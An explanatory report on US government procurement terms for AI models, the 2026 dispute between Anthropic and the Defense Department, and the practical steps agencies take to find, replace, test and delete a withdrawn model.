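In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general policy in an AI strategy memorandum, which directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract to buy AI services for the department within 180 days.

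The memorandum is an instruction to officials, so its "any lawful use" term binds a developer only once the developer signs a contract containing it. The developer then loses one of its main reasons for stopping. Under an ordinary usage policy, the developer can pursue a claim for breach if the customer uses the model in a forbidden way. Under an "any lawful use" term, it has no such claim unless the use is illegal, and it will rarely know enough about a classified operation to show that. The term doesn't by itself oblige the developer to renew its contract or keep an old model available.

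The department was negotiating with four companies at the time. In February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for unclassified Pentagon work. A senior official claimed that one of the three had also accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard for classified work, and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. A developer that refuses the standard therefore risks losing the business to a rival that accepts it.

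### GSA's AI clause, from draft to policy

On March 6, a week after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, GSA proposed an even stronger term for civilian agencies. Its draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given agencies an irrevocable license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system could not have refused a request because of its supplier's discretionary policies, although GSA did not ask suppliers to retrain their models. The law firm Venable pointed out in *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) that these terms would have applied whatever a supplier's commercial license said.

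Even this draft allowed a company to retire a model. Before retiring the old version, the company had to make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the successor for 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The draft targeted a supplier that stopped, or whose model refused, because it disapproved of a use.

Industry objected, and GSA removed both the lawful-purpose license and the ban on refusals from its revised draft of June 17. The new license covered only the work described in the contract and the features the supplier sold commercially. The lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) noted in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that a difficulty remained with AI companies that had no direct contract, which might not know they were supporting federal work. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with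 praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that Palantir, an integrator with much to lose if suppliers could not meet the terms, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, and contracting officers may also add it to existing ones. It stays in force until GSA cancels it or completes the rulemaking, for which the agency has given no dates.

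The final clause leaves the supplier free to retire a model, but it also lets the government suspend use of a model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed a performance problem. If the government terminates the contract for cause, the supplier may have to pay decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the value of the affected order, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The clause also overrides the supplier's terms of service wherever the two conflict, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

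The 30- and 15-day evaluation periods were kept, and they still require reasonable efforts. That wording probably allows an emergency shutdown, since keeping a dangerous model running for a month would be hard to call reasonable. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, by the technology consultant Zava (2026), explains that when another company controls the retirement date, the contractor has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor. Its example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic announced on September 30 that it would retire the model on November 30, so an agency buying through an integrator might not have heard until October 7 and would then have had 54 days to move.

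The clause may not apply to the developer. It defines a subcontractor as a firm that processes, transmits or handles government data. If Amazon runs a developer's model in accounts the developer cannot enter, the developer can argue that it handles no government data and that the duties apply only to Amazon and the integrator. Nvidia had urged GSA to tie obligations to the data for this kind of reason. That outcome would suit a developer that wants to avoid federal terms, but the agency would get no direct promise from the company most likely to discover a fault.

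### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to make sure that industry filled military orders. The Act lets the president require a company to accept defense orders that it can perform, and to fill them before its other customers' orders. Companies generally have to accept these "rated orders", and willfully refusing one is a crime, with a penalty of up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. A company that fills a rated order still gets paid for the work, and the Act protects it from claims by customers whose orders it delays. Most of these powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

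The rules let a company reject a rated order in some circumstances, such as when the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale or wants something it does not supply. How those exceptions apply to an AI model is unsettled. An order for continued access to a model the developer already sells to the department would be close to the Act's traditional use. If the department ordered the same model without the developer's usage restrictions, the developer could argue that the restrictions are part of its regular terms. The government would have the weakest case if it ordered a retrained model with fewer refusals, because the company would have to make a product it has never sold. The company might also argue that such an order violated its right to free speech.

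At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Act, treating Claude as essential to national security, to compel Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) called the two threats contradictory because "one labels us a security risk; the other labels Claude as essential". A military can depend on a supplier it distrusts, but it is odd to force that supplier to provide more of the product. Judge Lin treated the threat to invoke the Act as evidence against the department's later claim to fear sabotage.

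Although the department chose the designation, Hegseth announced on February 27 that Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months. President Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. No one had to test whether the government could enforce this, because Anthropic had already offered to help the department move to another supplier. Amodei had promised the day before that its models would stay available, on the terms Anthropic had proposed, for as long as the department required.

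The department could use the same power on a developer that had made no such offer and was trying to carry out a safety recall. If the department considered a hosted model essential, it could place a rated order for continued service. The developer would have to show that an exception applied, and neither the Act nor its regulations were written with a dangerous AI model in mind.

### Google's exit from Project Maven

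In the best-known case of an AI company leaving military work, Google let its contract expire, with no breach and no emergency. The Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to find vehicles, people and other objects in drone video. Google joined that September on an 18-month contract, as a subcontractor to ECS Federal.

Many Google employees learned of the work only in early 2018. In April, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking the company to leave "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. On June 1, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not seek another contract when the existing one ended in March 2019. A week later the company published AI principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

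Google left about nine months after announcing its departure, having finished the work it had agreed to do. It did not have to prove that the government had misused anything, and the Pentagon had time to find other suppliers. But in March 2019, *The Intercept* reported that, according to an internal email, the company taking over the work would still use Google's ordinary cloud computing service for part of it.

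Google's employees got their company out of Maven and drew public attention to the project, and other AI companies had to think about their own positions. But the employees did not stop the military use they objected to. Palantir took over a large part of the project, and Amazon and Microsoft also won work on it. Palantir's Maven Smart System later became one of the Pentagon's main platforms for analyzing intelligence and identifying targets.

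Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025, and by early 2026 the Pentagon was using Gemini. Letting a contract expire is legally the safest way for a developer to stop. But it is far too slow for a recall, and it suits a young project that several other suppliers could take over better than a model that a military has built into its daily work.

### Whether a developer can refuse to sell the next version

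A developer with no control over its existing model can still decline to sell the next one if the contract covers one named version and is about to end. Federal AI agreements can be short. Anthropic's $1-per-user offer to federal agencies was due to end on October 31, 2026, after a one-month extension (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). Four days before that, GSA announced an expanded deal with a 40% discount on usage (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). A developer can leave at an expiry date like this without breaking a promise.

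During a contract, whether a developer may stop depends on what it sold. If it promised access to its latest models, or updates for the length of the term, refusing to supply the next version would be a breach, and an option to extend the contract could prolong that promise for years. Hegseth's January memorandum calls for contracts of this kind. It directs the department to give its users new models within 30 days of public release and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A developer can still refuse such terms when it bids, but it will probably lose to one that accepts them.

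The developer also has to control its partners, because a license that lets a cloud host offer each new model to all of its customers includes the host's government customers unless the developer has excluded them. Refusing to sell a new version to the government does not protect a company from a rated order for it if the company already sells that version to others.

Retaliation can seriously harm a developer even when its refusal to supply the government is legal. Judge Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its own AI supplier, but held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit later upheld a designation under another law, so a developer cannot count on the courts to prevent retaliation. A developer can usually decline to sign its next contract, but the government may be able to make the consequences worse.

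### Assured supply or a right to stop

The government's first argument for assured supply is that officials should make military decisions because they answer to the president, Congress and the courts, while a software company answers to its owners. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. The official who spoke to Axios added that it is unclear what counts as mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon, and that the Pentagon cannot negotiate every case with a company.

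Under Secretary Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a meeting in December 2025 that the department could call them in real time to request an exception to a ban. If his account is accurate, a commander might have had to wait for the company's answer during an attack. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Even so, handling exceptions by telephone would have been a poor arrangement for both sides.

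The same official also conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies' models were "just behind" for specialized government work. That difficulty explains why the Pentagon wanted a guarantee, though the department had contributed to the problem by relying on one company's model on its classified networks.

Developers reply that they know best what their models cannot safely do. In a January email to Michael, Amodei said Anthropic's proposed limits were based on its knowledge of how the models behave and fail. In a public statement, he said today's models were too unreliable to control fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that a legal standard was too weak for surveillance because the law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model can combine millions of these records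 into detailed pictures of people's lives. Amodei accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

Anthropic and the government were closer on continuity than their public argument suggested, since Anthropic never asked for a right to cut off the military without warning. The government has a strong case against a supplier that stops during an operation because it disagrees with a policy. Its case is much weaker when the developer has found a dangerous defect, because a guaranteed supply of a compromised model doesn't help a commander. Yet the standard disputes clause does not distinguish between these reasons for stopping. A developer that finds such a defect can ask the contracting officer to suspend use of the model, and the government can do so immediately. If the officer refuses, the developer must either keep supplying the model or stop and argue later that the danger justified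 stopping.

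## Finding every use and putting something else in its place

After someone decides to withdraw a model, most of the remaining work falls to the agency and its contractors. They have to find everything that depends on the model and make it work some other way. An orderly removal has ten steps:

1. List every use of the model, including uses inside contractors' products.
2. Rank the uses by how much harm would follow if each one stopped.
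3. Choose a substitute for each use, which may be another model, ordinary software or a person.
4. Rebuild the prompts and automated workflows to suit the substitute.
5. Test the rebuilt system.
6. Get a new authorization to operate, if the change is large enough to need one.
7. Retrain the staff.
8. Run the old and new systems side by side.
9. Shut off the old model.
10. Delete every copy of it.

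Different uses can be at different steps at the same time. An office that uses the model only to summarize meetings might finish replacing it in a week, while engineers are still rebuilding an intelligence platform.

### Where the uses are

The easiest use to find is direct use, in which staff open a chatbot or the agency's own software sends requests to the model. Both leave traces in account lists, bills and network logs.

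A model used inside a contractor's product is harder to find because the agency may have bought a result without asking how the contractor produces it. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), for example, pays the company ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, and IRS officials told auditors they hadn't known that ID.me used AI to do this. To find these models, an agency has to question its contractors, who may have to question their own suppliers.

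Code and documents that the model helped write are even harder to find and replace. In April 2026, four technology trade associations supported Anthropic's court challenge with TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). They wrote that nobody can cleanly extract code written with Claude from a finished product, and that contractors often cannot tell which lines Claude helped write. This claim is credible, even though the associations wanted compliance to look difficult. A software project's change history shows who saved each change, but it may not show whether AI helped write it. Although some AI coding tools label their own work, users can turn the labels off.

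An agency needs to look for this old output if the model had a backdoor, or if it invented facts in reports that other offices still cite. If the government objects only to the supplier's terms, the old code is no more dangerous than before. A removal order can still cover that code. The associations complained that their members did not know whether the Pentagon's order did.

### What federal inventories record

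US civilian agencies must list their uses of AI every year, so a recall team would probably start with those lists. The 2025 lists contain about 3,600 uses, but sources disagree on how many agencies the lists cover and how much the total grew. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, more than double the 2024 figure. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41 agencies and growth of 69%. Some of the growth came from changes in reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425, though NASA told the news site that its actual use had not changed much.

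The lists would be of limited help in a recall even if every agency filled them in perfectly. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, requires details including the vendor's name and the system's authorization to operate, but not the model or its version. If an entry names an integrator as the vendor, a recall team cannot tell whether the product runs on Claude, Gemini or something else. Agencies may also report common uses collectively, including drafting documents and generating code, two of the main uses of language models. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit lists.

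Auditors have found that agencies often fill in the lists badly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on the IRS by Congress's audit office, found at least one quality problem in 62 of the 126 entries in the agency's internal inventory of AI uses. More than a quarter of the entries stated no benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked information such as whether the AI was in operation. The inventory left out ID.me's AI and several tools that criminal investigators used. In November 2022, the IRS began work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats, but it did not list the tool until June 2025.

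The IRS had suspended its quality reviews after staff cuts, and an official told the auditors that the agency had not checked thousands of contracting documents for AI. Searching those documents for the word "AI" would miss some uses, because contracts usually specify the outcome an agency wants and leave the choice of technology to the contractor.

The problems extend beyond one agency. In an earlier government-wide audit, GAO found that 15 of 20 agencies had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data about their uses in fiscal year 2022. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the required risk information. It also found that contractors had helped develop 72% of the fully deployed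 uses for which agencies gave details, so agencies would need a contractor's help to identify the model in most of these.

The military seems no better informed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) urged the Defense Department to improve its AI inventory process. Four years later, as the dispute with Anthropic came to a head, the department was asking its commands how much they used the company's tools, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026).

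### The search for Log4j

Security teams have already had to search the whole government for one hidden piece of software. Log4j is a free component that records what a program does, and developers had built it into thousands of products. In December 2021, the public learned of a flaw that let attackers take control of computers running it. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, examined the response in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022).

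The Board found that the search was slow because nobody had a "customer list". The volunteers who maintained Log4j did not know who used it, and many organizations did not know that products they had bought contained it. Common scanning tools often missed copies inside other components. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, gave civilian agencies two weeks to deal with the flaw and published a list of affected products that outside researchers helped build. One cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person. The Board still expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for a decade or longer.

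A hosted AI model is easier to trace at first, because the developer or cloud host knows which customers pay for it. But it leaves no file on the customer's computers for a scanner to find. If a contractor's product calls the model from the contractor's own cloud account, the agency's network logs may show only a connection to the contractor. Replacing a model is also harder than repairing Log4j. Most organizations could install a corrected version of Log4j, but an agency that loses a model usually needs a different one, which behaves differently.

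### What an AI bill of materials would add

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product. In principle, an agency that held one for every product could have searched them all for Log4j in minutes. But among the groups the Board interviewed, none that used these lists had found Log4j with one. Suppliers described components in different ways and sometimes left out version numbers, so computers could not search the lists reliably.

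In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries and the EU published a version of the software bill of materials for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that it groups the entries into seven clusters, including the models in a system, the datasets and the infrastructure it runs on. With such a list, an agency could search for one version of a model and find the contractors' products that contain it, which the federal inventories do not allow. The guidance is voluntary, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). In July, CISA and its partners updated their general standard for software, which now covers AI software and online services, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*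 (2026).

An AI bill of materials would be most useful for finding models inside contractors' products. It would not show which code or documents a model had helped to write. It could also go out of date quickly, because an integrator can switch its platform to another model in an afternoon. An agency would have to require a new list, in a searchable format, after every switch.

### Ranking the uses and choosing substitutes

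Once the agency has listed the uses, it decides which to deal with first. It can rank them by the harm that would follow if the work stopped. In a safety recall, it also needs to consider the harm of continuing the work with a faulty model. These considerations can conflict, since a tool that helps choose targets may be both the hardest to stop and the most dangerous to leave running. OMB's inventory form includes a question about whether a high-impact use has a fail-safe that limits serious harm, and a truthful answer would help the agency decide.

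An agency may have few substitutes to choose from. In February 2026, Claude was one of two large generative models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the only one among the most advanced, according to Defense One. A defense official said one reason was that Claude was the easiest to install on Amazon's cloud, which provides much of the department's computing. Google runs Gemini on its own cloud, and OpenAI's main partner was Microsoft. A rival model as capable as Claude might therefore still need months of engineering before it could run on the same network.

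Some work can go back to ordinary software or people. After the order to remove Claude, some Pentagon staff searched large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. The work is slower this way, and an office that has lost staff since it adopted the model may not have enough people to do it.

### Minutes for the model, months for the system

Changing the model itself can be trivial. An integrator's platform usually stores the model's name and network address as settings. If a substitute is already running on the same network, an engineer can change the settings, and the next request will go to the new model. "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones," a source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The source didn't say how long a swap takes, but the magazine put it at minutes.

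The system around the model takes much longer to change. Developers write prompts by trial and error to suit one model. They write software to read answers in a certain format, and they set up agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps using other tools. If the old model also turned documents into numerical codes for a search index, engineers have to process every document again, because the new model's codes will not match. Defense One's sources added that operators would have to reconfigure the data going into the models and reconsider how they share data with the intelligence agencies.

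Palantir's Maven Smart System shows how far this can go. It used many prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. The same report quoted the longest published estimate for replacing Claude, from Joe Saunders, the chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, meanwhile spoke only of when the move would start, in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The estimates look contradictory until one compares what they measure:

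| Estimate | Who gave it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Scientific American | Replacing one model with another on a classified network |
| More than a month | Cameron Stanley, in Bloomberg Government | The wait before the move away from Claude could start |
| Three months or longer | Unnamed sources, in Defense One | Regaining an equally powerful tool on classified networks |
| At least six months, in some cases | Trade associations, in TechNet's brief | Contractors' development work to replace Claude with equal security |
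| Twelve months or longer | The same unnamed sources, in Defense One | Replacing the whole capability |
| 12 to 18 months | Joe Saunders, in Air Force Times | Certifying a new system that replaces an existing one |

All six estimates are forecasts, and several came from people with an interest in the answer. Contractors facing an expensive order, for example, have reason to stress the delay. But the estimates are compatible, because an agency could swap the model in minutes, spend several months rebuilding and testing its workflows, and wait longer still for approval. Saunders was describing the replacement of a whole system, so his figure probably overstates the delay for an agency that keeps its platform and changes only the model.

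### What breaks when the model changes

In several experiments in 2026, researchers replaced one language model with another and measured the effects. The average effect was often small, but a replacement with a better overall score can still fail at some tasks the old model handled well.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared how older and newer versions from six model families judged whether documents were relevant to a search. The researchers counted a regression when the newer version lost something the older one could do. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, the regression rate was 28.0% with one prompt and 11.5% with another, so the wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. These rates count only losses, and the newer model may have gained more elsewhere. Still, the researchers called the idea of a "drop-in" replacement fundamentally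 flawed.

When a model is recalled, the quickest substitute is often the previous version. In the same experiment, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 produced a regression rate of 6.7%, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgments. An agency that has adapted its work to a new model therefore can't assume that the old one will be an adequate fallback.

Small changes in format can also stop an automated workflow. In a limited manual test of several Claude versions, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, while another wrapped its answers in extra data. Some added explanations to answers that should have contained only code. A person would ignore the extra sentence, but a program that accepts only code might crash. One database function passed every test on one day and failed a security test the next, with the same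 version of the model, which suggests that the supplier had made an unannounced change.

Results for reused prompts were mixed:

- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved prompts among 11 models on a reasoning test with 400 items. A prompt tuned for one model lowered another's accuracy by 1.4% on average.
- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tried 49 such transfers on 559 chess puzzles. The borrowed prompt helped in 31 cases, hurt in 16 and made no difference in two.
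- *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) found that advice drawn from a model's own reasoning raised its score on coding tasks by 3.5 points on average. Advice drawn from a different model raised it by 1.3.
- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts as far as each of six models would tolerate, then tried them on the others. Most still worked, but one model's prompt failed on all five of the others.

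A team replacing a model can therefore reasonably start with its old prompts, but it has to test each one because it can't predict from these results which will fail.

Agents bring a further risk because they act with less supervision. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured how often agents still followed their rules after being pressured to break them. They did so 97.1% of the time with Google's Gemma as the underlying model and 93.8% of the time with the Chinese model GLM, which means they broke their rules about twice as often with GLM. The difference was 3.3 percentage points, but given the size of the experiment, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.7 to 6.2.

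Switching models in the middle of a task can introduce new errors. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested every pairing of nine models, switching just before the last turn of a conversation. In conversations about a written passage, the incoming model sometimes built on the previous model's answers without checking them against the text. The worst switch lowered the score by about 0.04, another raised it by about the same amount, and switches among versions of GPT-5 made almost no difference. For an agency, this favors a substitute from the same family, unless the whole family has the same fault.

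Small errors add up when a system calls a model several times. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a typical business application in which one question passes through a safety check, a step that works out what the user wants, a rewriting step, a search-based answer and a final formatting step. If the new model handles 97% of cases correctly at each step, and its errors are independent, only about 86% of questions (0.97⁵) would pass through all five without an error. Engineers have to retest each step as well as the whole chain.

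### Testing the replacement

It makes sense to prepare tests before they are needed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes that organizations keep a fixed set of important cases and past failures, and run it automatically whenever the model changes. The testers look for new factual errors, weaker refusals and leaks of sensitive information, but do not require identical wording.

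This method depends on good reference answers. If an agency is removing a model because it invents sources or has a backdoor, its answers may be wrong, and a replacement that disagrees with them may be right. People therefore have to check at least some of the cases. For classified work, only people with the right clearance and expertise can do that, and the removal has often disrupted their own work.

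Rare failures also take a lot of testing to find. If a replacement makes no serious error in 300 representative cases, the agency can be 95% confident only that the replacement's serious error rate is below about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the agency would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error. Even at a 0.1% error rate, a system that handles thousands of reports a day could make several serious errors daily.

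### Getting the new system approved

After testing, the agency may need a new authorization to operate. Engineers document their changes, and security staff examine the system for weaknesses. Each problem they find can send the system back for more work.

How long this takes varies widely. A contractor told Reuters that recertifying systems built on Anthropic's products could take months, well under the 12 to 18 months Saunders gave for a new system. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months." These are experienced people's impressions, so an agency planning a withdrawal would get a better estimate from how long its own recent approvals took.

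The Defense Department has tried several ways to speed up approval. Since 2022, it has offered continuous authorization, which lets a team that constantly monitors its system release changes without seeking approval each time. Its Software Fast Track program, launched in 2025, aims to replace some slow paperwork with outside security assessments and software bills of materials. Later that year, the department announced a new risk management process with more automation and more sharing of approvals, so that one office can accept another's security evidence.

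Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum sets a much more ambitious target of having new models within 30 days of public release. If the department met it, an agency that lost one model would usually have recent alternatives on hand. But the target covers only the new model's arrival, not the approval of every system built on an older one. An analyst might be able to chat with the new model after a month but wait much longer for an approved intelligence platform that uses it. Faster approval also leaves less time to find hidden faults, which could make a later recall more likely.

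### Retraining staff and running both systems

Experienced users know which questions their model answers badly and which outputs to check. Much of this knowledge is out of date once the model is replaced. Kahn worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, in the first weeks after a change. Staff may keep checking for the old model's mistakes and overlook the new one's. According to Scientific American, the change will probably be hardest on the heaviest users, who built the most customized workflows. Training should therefore include examples of the new model's errors as well as instructions for its menus.

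Running both systems side by side is the best way to collect such examples. Staff give the same work to each system, compare the results and keep relying on the old one until the new one has proved reliable. The trial should last long enough to include unusual work, such as a quarterly report or a crisis. It takes extra computing and staff time, and is possible only while the old model is safe enough to keep running. If the old model has a backdoor, the agency could at most run past cases on the new system and have people check the answers.

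### Shutting off and deleting the old model

Administrators shut off a model by canceling its access keys, removing it from the platform's menu and blocking its network address. Some users will probably have missed or ignored the warnings. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a paper on how software projects handle model retirements, cites earlier research showing that Java programmers largely ignore notices that a function is being phased out and never update most of the code that uses it.

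To find uses that the inventory missed, administrators sometimes switch a service off for an hour and see who complains. They can also trace each failed request in the logs to its source. An hour's outage does no harm with a meeting summarizer, but before trying this on a system that supports military operations, administrators would need to warn commanders and have people ready to take over.

Deletion comes last because the agency may need to go back to the old model if the new system fails. Someone then has to erase the weights and any retrained versions from servers, backups and test machines. If the model was hosted, the host has to erase it, and the agency can only ask for written confirmation. Federal law still requires the agency to preserve official records, which can include prompts and answers. After a safety recall, investigators may also need a copy of the faulty model to find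 out what went wrong. The agency or developer could keep one on an isolated machine used for nothing else, and record who has access.

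## The removal of Claude from US government systems, 2026

The Defense Department stopped using Claude 220 days after President Trump ordered the government to stop using it. Some civilian agencies ended their staff's access on the day of the order. The Defense Department took longer mainly because it had built the model further into its work, though a war, two lawsuits and a good deal of deliberate delay also contributed.

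### How the military came to depend on Claude

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. Through Palantir and Amazon Web Services, it became the first frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) on the government's classified networks, according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. The August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records the steps that followed. The Defense Department's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. The department began using Claude Gov in March 2025, and in June it and the General Services Administration (GSA) approved Claude for sensitive unclassified work, up to impact level 5. In July, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement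 worth up to $200 million. A month later, GSA arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

Claude's most important use was in Palantir's Maven Smart System. Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion, according to the Reuters report in Air Force Times. Pentagon staff also used Claude Code widely to write software, and some had built their own agents to sift through large amounts of data. By early 2026, removing Claude meant replacing a model, a programming tool and many small systems staff had built themselves.

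### The orders

In a Truth Social post at 3:47 p.m. on Friday, February 27, Trump told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War". The Associated Press article *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) interpreted this to mean that most agencies had to stop at once and only the Pentagon had six months. A little over an hour after the post, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

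Hegseth signed the formal determination afterwards, on March 3, Anthropic received notice on March 4, and the Pentagon announced the designation on March 5, as Fortune (2026) reported. In a memorandum, the department's Chief Information Officer then told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks, and to write the ban into current and future contracts. Judge Lin dates the memorandum March 5. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit dates it March 6 and quotes it as requiring removal "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at the latest. The deadline was therefore September 1 or 2, a few days after Hegseth's six-month period ended.

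| Date in 2026 | Days after the first order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | 0 | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban; the first civilian agencies cut access |
| March 4 | 5 | Anthropic receives the formal designation |
| March 5 or 6 | 6 or 7 | The Pentagon gives its components 180 days |
| March 26 | 27 | Judge Lin blocks the two directives and one designation |
| April 8 | 40 | The D.C. Circuit leaves the other designation in force |
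| August 27 | 181 | Judge Lin rules mostly for Anthropic |
| September 1 or 2 | 186 or 187 | The 180 days run out |
| September 10 | 195 | Under Secretary Michael says about 90% of the work has moved |
| September 25 | 210 | The D.C. Circuit rules for the government |
| October 5 | 220 | The Pentagon confirms that it has stopped using Claude |
| October 13 | 228 | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |

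### Civilian agencies cut access within days

On the day of the order, GSA removed all Anthropic models from USAi, its platform for offering AI to other agencies. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, blocked Claude the same day. The Federal Housing Finance Agency announced it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. An internal State Department instruction called for canceling everything with Anthropic "ASAP" and removing it as a subcontractor. On Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model.

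Most of the other agencies in the court record acted during the following week. The Treasury announced its ban on Monday, March 2, and had removed the models by the end of the week. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on Tuesday. The Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, and offices in the Commerce Department took Anthropic's products off their systems.

Administrators could move this fast because they only had to remove Claude from menus, disable accounts and block network addresses. They switched the model off before finding out what depended on it, whereas an orderly removal would identify dependencies first. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, told employees on March 2, three days after the order, to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The court record shows when these agencies lost access to Claude, but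 not when they replaced the work it did or how much of that work stopped.

Some of the cut-offs were also provisional. The VA suspended Claude "until further guidance", and Judge Lin later found that the VA, Health and Human Services, Commerce, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission had made no final decision. An administrator who has only blocked a model can unblock it just as quickly, which may have made it easier to act on a Friday afternoon.

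Some defense contractors dropped Claude almost as fast. Within days, ten start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defense work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief. J2's managing partner said that companies with large defense contracts interpreted the requirements very strictly. Contractors had more to lose than Pentagon staff did if they misjudged the ban's scope.

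### Why the military took months

**Staff did not want to give Claude up.** In mid-March, Pentagon employees and contractors told Reuters that they thought Claude was better than the alternatives. One IT contractor said career technology staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Some employees were "slow-rolling" the replacement while still building workflows with Claude. Others complied because they didn't want to end their careers over it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle before the six months ended.

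It was reasonable to expect a deal. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government's position was still unsettled six months later. On September 3, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, as Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. Anyone who expected a deal had reason to leave Claude's workflows intact, because rebuilding them would be wasted effort if Anthropic came back. Contractors also had to decide whether to move to a rival for good or remove Claude in a way they could quickly undo.

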